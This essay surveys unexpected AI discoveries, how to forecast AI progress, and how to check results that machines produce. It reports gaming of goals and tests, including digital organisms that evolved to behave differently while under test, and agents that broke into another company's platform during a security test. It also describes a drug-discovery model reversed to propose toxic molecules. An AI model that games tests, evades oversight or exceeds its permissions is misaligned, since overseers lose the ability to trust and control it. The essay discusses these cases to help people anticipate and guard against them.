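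In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal models that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, re-proved it within weeks and extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The proof uses the fact that polynomials can be multiplied very efficiently. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each term by term takes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ multiplications, but one can instead evaluate both at 199 points, multiply the 199 pairs of values and reconstruct the product from those. Matrix multiplications can be embedded in polynomial multiplications, and the proof packs them in unusually tightly. One long polynomial multiplication has obvious room for two shorter ones, at its low and high ends, and the proof fits in a third. *Matrix Multiplication from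 Polynomial Packings* (2026) reaches the same bound by a more elementary route.

The larger surprise came on 24 November, when OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. The argument works by contradiction, as Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains:

1. Suppose that the exponent were below 9/4.
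2. Then there would be algebraic identities for compressing many separate networks, each of which checks a list for repeated items, into one smaller network.
3. Repeating the compression would make the network smaller than the provable minimum for that kind of checking.
4. So the exponent is not below 9/4.

OpenAI also supplied the exponent result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 2.25 than by anyone being able to prove an exponent above 2 at all. For $n = 1{,}024$, the new exponent means about 6 million multiplications, while optimists had hoped for one million. The result doesn't change daily computing, because nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

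There had been some warning, but it was hard to interpret. For years researchers had been proving limits on what the known approaches could achieve. Lipton (2018), in *Limits on Matrix Multiplication*, discussed one such result and asked whether the record of the day might be the best possible. By August 2026 researchers knew that broad generalizations of the leading method could not prove an exponent below about 2.3078. This was poor evidence that the true exponent was well above 2, although that conclusion would have been right. OpenAI's model then got below 2.3078 with a different method. Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of the new proof cannot get below 9/4, which is the true exponent. Both barriers are theorems about what a method can do, and nobody could have told from the theorems alone which one matched the true exponent.

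A better sign was the gap between what people had proved and what they believed. Before October, the proofs allowed any exponent from 2 to 2.371, but most experts expected a value at one end of that range. The unit distance problem had a similar gap. The best upper bound had stood since 1984, far above what Erdős's grid achieves, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes. A gap like this shows where an unexpected answer is possible, though not what the answer will be.

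Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports another OpenAI result from October, a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This was the widely believed assumption that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology rely on it, and many of them show that a fast algorithm is impossible *if* the hypothesis holds. Those theorems are still true, but they no longer rule out fast algorithms. Much of cryptography also rests on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Anyone who depends on such an assumption can prepare now, without predicting whether it will prove false, by writing it down, noting which systems would fail with it, and having a replacement ready.

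### A result nobody asked for

The November proof contained a second discovery, which OpenAI had not announced. To reach its contradiction, the model needed a minimum size for circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* puts this minimum at about $n(\log n)^a$ logic gates for a list of size $n$, where $a$ is a positive constant. This grows only slightly faster than $n$, but all previously known bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to $n$. Ryan Williams of MIT called the area "almost a black hole" for research since the early 1970s.

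Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the bound while reading the paper, and the news came out on 4 December, ten days after publication. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports Zamir's view that the bound may matter more than the matrix result. He said that if the chance of someone eventually settling P versus NP was 1% yesterday, perhaps it is now 5%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zamir found the paper long, confusing and badly written, and did not know whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed it before release.

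In mathematics this is a pleasant surprise, and outsiders found it quickly because the paper was public. It is more worrying as a precedent for control. A developer that wants to delay or limit a dangerous result has to know that it has one. Here the decisive statement was in the abstract, and the developer still said nothing about it. If a model had used an unknown weakness in an encryption system as a step in some other argument, publishing the argument would have revealed the weakness. The obvious precaution is to check each result before release, perhaps with a second model, and list everything that follows from it, including what nobody asked about. This would take a lot of reading, as *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post, counts 722 manuscripts in the October release alone, from about 4,000 problems that a single model tried.

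### Unexpected means

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, beside one of Lee's. Professionals considered that too far from the edge for such a move, and some commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

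The developers could see afterwards that the move was also surprising by AlphaGo's own estimates. A network in the program trained to imitate human players put the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000, but the rest of the program, which had learned from playing against itself, rated the move highly. A large disagreement between what a person would do and what the system rates as good is a simple warning sign of unexpected means, and it is available before the outcome is known. It would also flag some blunders, and it requires a good model of what people would do. Go has such a model because players have recorded so many games, but somebody would have to build one for research strategies.

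Move 37 was a legal way to achieve the intended goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects cases in which a program met the stated goal but missed the intended one. In digital evolution, which imitates natural selection, a computer repeatedly copies candidate programs or simulated bodies with random changes, scores them and keeps the best. In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures that moved fast and expected them to walk or crawl, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. In another, a system for repairing faulty programs had to fix one that sorted lists. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so the repaired program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program learned to play moves extremely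 far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed and lost.

The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster there. Copying rates levelled off and then rose again. He had been using the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them. They stopped copying during the test, then copied quickly once they were back in the main population. When he made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones, some organisms evolved to copy fast only part of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

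People usually discovered such tricks by watching the simulation or noticing a score that looked too good. The written score already differed from what people wanted, and a sceptical colleague could have looked for that difference beforehand by asking for the laziest way to score full marks. The question is more urgent with today's agents because they can act outside a simulation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's platform during a cybersecurity test.

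### Devices that work for unknown reasons

In other cases the system does what people wanted, but they still can't explain how. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) had a program search for better detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down long arms and compare them when they return. The physicists let the program arrange lasers, mirrors and other parts almost freely and scored each arrangement in simulation. Some of its designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that they could with the best human design for a future detector.

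The layouts were so tangled and asymmetrical that the physicists could not make sense of them at first. Adhikari has described months of work on one design, which sent the light around an extra ring some three kilometres long. The design reduced quantum noise in a way that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment, so part of the explanation was already in the literature. Nobody has built these detectors, and the evidence that they work depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

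Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, trained a network to predict how an arbitrary pattern of metal on a chip would behave at radio frequencies, then used it to search for patterns with the properties they wanted. Engineers normally combine known components with regular shapes, but the search produced blotchy patterns that look random. The team manufactured some of them and measured good performance. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people cannot really understand the designs and that engineers still have to catch the ones that fail.

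People who use such a chip have little reason to worry as long as they stay within the conditions they have measured. People relied on many materials and medicines before anyone could explain them. The trouble comes when conditions change, because without an explanation users don't know which conditions matter. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell found an extreme case in 2002, when they used digital evolution to build an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One successful circuit generated no signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver and was picking up the signal of a nearby computer. Repeated tests on the same bench would not have revealed this, but a single test in another room would have.

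The precaution for an unexplained device is to test it while varying whatever its designers held constant, such as temperature, location, power supply and neighbouring equipment, and to use it only within the range tested. This is feasible for a chip but much harder for a medicine or a new AI system, which meets too many conditions for any laboratory to test one by one.

### An unexpected use

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to propose new drug molecules and avoid toxic ones. When a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked for a talk on how drug-discovery AI might be misused, the company's researchers reversed the scoring to favour predicted toxicity. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, report that in less than six hours the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored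 above their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

These predictions of toxicity could be wrong, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Making a dangerous chemical also takes materials, skill and equipment, each of which gives somebody a chance to intervene. The exercise mainly showed that the people best placed to foresee misuse had failed to do so. They had spent years predicting toxicity in order to avoid it, and wrote that they had hardly considered how their work could be misused.

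They therefore recommend that researchers in this field learn about misuse as part of their training, that companies provide somewhere to report concerns, and that developers consider controlling who can use a model instead of publishing everything. The case also suggests asking what any system that optimizes a score would produce if somebody reversed the score. Asking this takes a minute, requires no knowledge of the molecules, and would have revealed the kind of danger years before anyone saw the actual output.

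### Are these surprises shallow?

A sceptic can reply that in nearly all of these cases people defined the problem and the machine only searched for a solution. People wrote the rules of Go, chose the metal grid and defined the score for a molecule. On this view the results may be useful, but the only surprise is which result the search found, since everyone knew it would find one.

This description seems fair for Go, the chips and the molecules, but how well it fits mathematics depends on the work in question. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where using Strassen's trick twice takes 49. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the new method gives an exponent of $\log_4 48$, about 2.79, which is slightly below Strassen's 2.807 but far above the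 record of 2.371. The October proof lowered that record to 2.25, and Amanov and colleagues credit it with new ideas. Describing the proof as the result of a search through the space of possible proofs doesn't help anyone foresee it, because that space contains every proof that anyone will ever write.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes a sharper sceptical case about the unit distance result. OpenAI had probably tried many open problems before solving one, and a mathematician soon got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the output. The success may therefore not mean that the newer model was more capable. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* mentions a study published in November in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. This is a good objection to treating the result as a measure of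 progress between models. But it makes preparation harder, because the ability was publicly available before anyone knew it existed. Testing existing models much harder on important problems would give earlier warning of such abilities.

According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the unit distance proof cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but pioneered no new technique. OpenAI's August results included a construction of "non-sofic" groups, which settled a central open question in group theory. Scientific American reports a complaint that the company's first announcement left out two recent human papers that had laid the groundwork. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, still called the result both creative and elementary. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so doing this is only weak evidence against originality. It does help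 with anticipation, because a burst of human progress on an old problem suggests that a model may soon be able to solve it.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI across the sciences, makes the sceptical case most carefully. It finds no AI discovery that changed a paradigm, the basic framework in which a field works. In Jedlička's account, AI's greatest successes solved specific, existing problems within frameworks people had built. Claims of novelty can also be overstated. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, suggested a target for treating a form of leukaemia, but the chemist Derek Lowe pointed out that researchers had already investigated it. Yet Jedlička also rejects the stronger claim that these systems can only recombine what they have read, arguing that the mathematical results of the time refute it.

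Jedlička consulted his web sources in June 2026, before most of the evidence from mathematics arrived. The August results already felt different to some specialists. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) enjoyed the earlier Erdős problems but felt the importance of the new ones "in my bones". He had spent a couple of years on one of them as a graduate student. The October results included what *New Math from OpenAI* calls a major breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis, though not a proof, and more results came in November. Williams cannot yet say precisely how the circuit argument works, but calls it a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation. It will take some years to tell whether other researchers can use it to prove things that were out of reach. If they can, it will have changed how a field works, which Jedlička had not found any AI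 result to have done.

In mathematics, the claim that AI only recombines known ideas no longer holds up, and the claim that it has produced nothing paradigm-changing is doubtful. Jedlička's verdict still looks right in chemistry and biology, because results there have to be tested in experiments. Apart from the circuit bound, his point about existing problems has also held up fairly well, since people chose the roughly 4,000 problems in the October run.

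An innovation's originality is a poor guide to its danger. The 40,000 molecules came from a search in a space that chemists had defined, and Ofria's organisms had no ideas at all. The sceptic's point is more useful as advice about control. When people define the space and the score, they can change either, or forbid part of the space, before the search begins. When a model is free to use number theory to solve a geometry problem, they have no defined space to edit and must rely on examining its output.

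| Kind of surprise | Example | What might have given warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected answer | The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4, when many expected 2 | A wide gap between the proved bounds, with experts confident about one end of it |
| Result nobody asked for | The circuit bound inside the matrix multiplication paper | A review, before release, of everything the result implies |
| Unexpected but legitimate means | AlphaGo's move 37 | A move that the program rated highly and thought a person very unlikely to play |
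| Loophole in the goal | Digital organisms that stopped copying while under test | Asking for the laziest way to pass; test inputs that never change |
| Means nobody can explain | Radio chips and designs for gravitational-wave detectors | Tests that vary what the designers held constant; neglected theory in the literature |
| Unexpected use | The drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules | Asking what the system would produce if somebody reversed its score |

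## Forecasting what AI systems will invent, and when

A wide gap between proved bounds shows where a surprise could come from, but people who have to prepare for one also want to know how likely it is and when it might happen. Forecasters have a fairly standard method for estimating both, and enough of their forecasts about AI can now be checked to judge how well it works.

### From a question to a score

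A forecast needs a question that somebody can later settle. "Will AI transform mathematics?" is too vague, but "Will an AI system reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025?" is specific enough once the writer has said who judges the result. People often argue over who had the decisive idea behind an innovation, so when a question asks about AI "solving" a problem, the writer also has to specify how much human help is allowed.

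A small error in wording can misrepresent a forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The organisers first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the organisers corrected the report and its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

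Once a forecaster has a usable question, she looks for a *base rate*, meaning how often similar things have happened before, or for a trend in measured data. She then adjusts for whatever is different this time. The organisers collect forecasts from several people, combine them, usually by taking the median, and score everyone when the answer is known.

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*,

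$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In 2022 a group of experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so the experts' score is $(0.086 - 1)^2$, or about 0.84. Had the systems failed, it would have been 0.007.

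The square is there to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but announces $p$. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. She gains nothing by exaggerating or by hedging. The second term is the part she can't avoid, because an event with a probability of 50% will surprise even a perfect forecaster half the time.

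Squaring the errors also explains why combining forecasts helps. If three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.31, while the squared error of their median forecast is 0.25. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but if everyone's forecast is too low, the median is too low as well.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They discussed their forecasts in four stages, with incentives both to be accurate and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI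 released ChatGPT.

The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to come due. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance, and these are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
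| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, and the superforecasters did so more severely. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, so both would have done better by answering 50% throughout. This comparison is a little unfair to cautious forecasters, because the table lists only things that happened and omits the many things they rightly doubted.

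Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The reason seems to be that both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, whereas they had expected too little in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be due as much to general optimism about their own subjects as to special insight, and a regulator shouldn't assume that the more optimistic expert is the better informed one.

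Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. People who did well on the 38 short-run questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who did badly.

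LEAP is partly an attempt to get quicker feedback. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth survey, from June 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from the previous summer, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Nobody can score that question for years, but repeating it shows how much people have changed their minds. The same survey asked about near-term results on a particular AI benchmark, which can be scored much sooner. The ninth, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The tenth covered benefits, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible effects of rapid progress. Nearly all these questions are about when AI will reach some level or what it will do to society,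 and hardly anyone asks a panel to predict specific inventions, such as a particular molecule or theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

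One earlier forecasting question comes close to this event. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, about 14 months before the proof. The question is about a kind of innovation, so it doesn't specify which problem will be solved or how, and the phrase "substantially assist" avoids most disputes about credit.

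At the time, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. The other six had stayed open for 25 years. The base rate was therefore one solution in about 155 problem-years, or 0.6% per problem per year. At that rate, the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the next 14 months was below 1%, and the chance of a solution to at least one of the six was 4% or 5%.

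The arithmetic is fine, but the rate describes human mathematicians. Anyone who expected AI to change it had to estimate by how much, and in the summer of 2025 there was no record of AI succeeding on problems of this rank to base an estimate on. Bloom was in much the same position with his list of Erdős problems in April 2026. Base rates are least useful just after a new kind of inventor arrives, when people most want them.

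Asking about all six problems at once makes the forecast easier but less useful to anyone who depends on one of them. A single event, even a famous one, is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Someone who gave a 5% chance to an event that happened may have been badly wrong or just unlucky, and only their record over many questions can show which.

### Curves that held for years

Since forecasters struggled to beat trend lines, it matters which trends in AI are reliable. The longest-standing one is in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers test it on text it has not seen and calculate its *loss*,

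$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this quantity, under the name log-perplexity, for the company's models since 2022, measured on its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026 scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from $e^{-0.99}$, or 37%, to 47%.

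Researchers found years ago that loss tends to follow a *scaling law*, roughly

$$L = L_\infty + aC^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $L_\infty$ is a floor set by whatever is truly unpredictable in the text. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing removes about 11% of the remaining distance to the floor. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap models and estimate how a large one will score before paying for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief scientist, still calls loss an excellent research tool for this sort of forecast.

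It is hard to predict from a model's loss what the model will invent. OpenAI stresses in its post that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky making the same point, that "Not one soul upon the Earth" predicted it. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that he doesn't know what they will be, so the forecast covers timing and almost nothing else.

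Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are nearly the same, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index.

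A second curve tracks abilities more directly. METR, a research group, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

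METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every 7 months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated doubling time of about 3.5 months for models since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, the horizon would reach 5.4 hours after six months at the old rate and 9.8 hours at the new one. The model measured at that point had a horizon of 12 hours, which seems to favour the new rate, but METR's uncertainty range for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours and so includes both predictions. Forecasters therefore can't use this measurement to choose between the rates, even though the choice greatly affects plans for next year. Another year of growth would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 39 at the old rate, and to about 130, or more than three working weeks, at the new one.

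### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with OpenAI's internal data on the real research tasks that staff give to agents. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve implied, and the gap was widening. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

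This is a good criticism of using time horizons to predict what AI can do in an ordinary office. It is weaker for mathematics and for finding software flaws, where the real work is often easy to grade.

The *AI 2027* scenario also looks too slow on another measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up in progress at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Models of the whole process disagree by years. In February 2026, a simple eight-parameter model listed in METR's *Notes* put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, while thezvi's naive extension of the newer data puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly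 been too slow, but anyone who moves every AI forecast earlier will predict some advances too early, wherever messy work or physical equipment limits the pace.

### When the trend breaks

In November 2026, OpenAI's loss figures posed a more serious problem for forecasters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models and estimated from the data where the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

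Suppose someone wants to predict when a model will get from 0.76 to 0.70, the level at which OpenAI expects the next abilities to appear. This would take 2.7 years on the old slope and less than five months on the new one. Fitting either line more carefully would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about which slope will hold, and that depends on why the slope changed.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to AI doing the research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and made the delayed progress all at once. If so, the steep line will flatten, and a sensible rate would be the average over the whole period, about 0.23 in four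 years, which puts 0.70 about a year away. The flat stretch before the break fits this explanation well, since thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses. But if AI contributions are already driving the change, even the steep line could underestimate the pace.

Part of the break may also be an artefact of a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the slope before 2026 look flatter than it was. It would then account for some of the factor of seven, but not for the steep fall among later models that share the newer method.

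Progress on other measures has changed pace at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures of ability around the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looks at developers separately and finds that each sped up once, with the rate of improvement roughly doubling for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. The later speed-up may have come from Anthropic adopting the same technique as OpenAI.

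Forecasters should therefore try to predict breaks in trends too. Several have occurred within about two years, so anyone extending a curve for three more years should expect at least one more and widen the forecast range. Popper's distinction between a trend and a law applies here, because forecasters knew the slope of the loss curve quite precisely but lacked similarly precise knowledge of the conditions that kept it there.

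### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems that produce inventions may also be able to predict them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether models could predict 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned each advance into questions of up to four types: whether it would happen by a given date, which of four approaches would achieve it, how the model itself would try to achieve it, and when it would appear.

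The main comparison with people covers 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly, barely better than chance. People also chose the right approach more often (67% to 40%). But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The human participants also answered after the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized, but that can't rule out the influence of news they only half remembered.

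Newer models took the test without a human comparison, and their results varied by type of question. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79.2% of the time, against 53.0% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on the yes-or-no questions, where always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late.

One question was whether research would show by December 2025 that a certain way of acting on opioid receptors strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without making side effects worse. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a novel and narrow claim had a low base rate, and guessed November 2029 as the date. The finding had appeared by the deadline. The reasoning was sound, because most claims that specific never come true, but the test included this one only because it had come true.

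The same selection affects the dates. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who spreads her guesses sensibly over several years is bound to look late. A few questions in the test avoid this problem because they are about events that were still in the future. In April 2026 the best score on a computer-use benchmark was 79.6%, and every model asked when it would pass 83% gave a date later than the true one, which was in May. This suggests that selection does not explain all of the lateness, though this is only one case. GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training data ended than on those about later advances. These questions must therefore measure something besides foresight, perhaps the ability to spot small changes in a claim.

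Wen and others (2025) found that models did better than experts at picking the better of two research ideas. This can be reconciled with Wu and colleagues' results, because choosing between ideas already written down resembles the four-option question, on which current models are strong. Predicting whether something will happen at all also requires a sense of how much effort people will put in and how often such efforts fail.

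Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that superforecasters are confident AI will soon beat them on a general forecasting benchmark, and recommends that people and AI work together. Like other forecasting companies, Good Judgment has a stake in the question, and its recommendation is what one would expect from a company that sells superforecasting. For scientific advances, the evidence so far supports using models to rank research ideas and suggest possibilities that people have missed, while leaving the job of estimating probabilities to a group of people whose past forecasts have been scored.

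### What a forecaster can responsibly offer

At the end of 2026, a forecaster can reasonably predict that AI systems will keep settling well-known problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where experiments don't hold them back. She can also predict that OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.70 between about five months and 2.7 years after a model with a loss of 0.76, provided that spending on computing continues and nobody deliberately slows down. She should also say what would change her mind, such as two or three new models back on the old slope, which would favour the backlog explanation.

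A range that wide is still useful to someone who knows the consequences of acting too late. A company that needs a year to replace an encryption system has to start before the earliest date in the range, regardless of its midpoint, while a company that can switch in a week may wait for better evidence.

The content of AI inventions mostly can't be forecast, and the results for GPT-5.4 show roughly where the limit lies. When the model had to propose its own method, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 in Wu and colleagues' evaluation for resemblance to the method that worked, although many were plausible. When given four candidates, it usually picked the right one. Forecasting content becomes realistic once somebody has drawn up a short list of possible answers, and nobody had listed the winning construction for the unit distance problem.

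## Checking a result that people did not produce and may not understand

People can examine an invention they could not have predicted, and examining it is often much easier than inventing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check on paper that 83 × 97 works. The person checking doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine found the numbers, or how.

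Some claims are easier to check than others. A counterexample is usually easy to check, because a single case is enough to refute a general statement. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of one model's attempts at 100 conjectures, sets out several counterexamples in full so that readers can check them by hand. A claim that no method can beat some limit, like the lower bound on matrix multiplication, is harder to check, because the reader has to follow the whole argument. Some claims have no quick check. If a company says that a medicine is safe to take for ten years, testing that directly takes about ten years.

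### What a proof assistant checks

The strongest check is a formal proof. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written as computer code, and Lean is a widely used one. The writer states the definitions, the theorem and then the proof, and every step must follow by fixed rules from the definitions, a few axioms, or something already proved. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the writer calls the numbers $2m$ and $2n$ and gives $m+n$ as the number whose double is their sum. A core part of Lean, the *kernel*, then confirms that $2m+2n = 2(m+n)$ follows from the rules of arithmetic. A proof about fluids or quantum fields works the same way, with far more steps.

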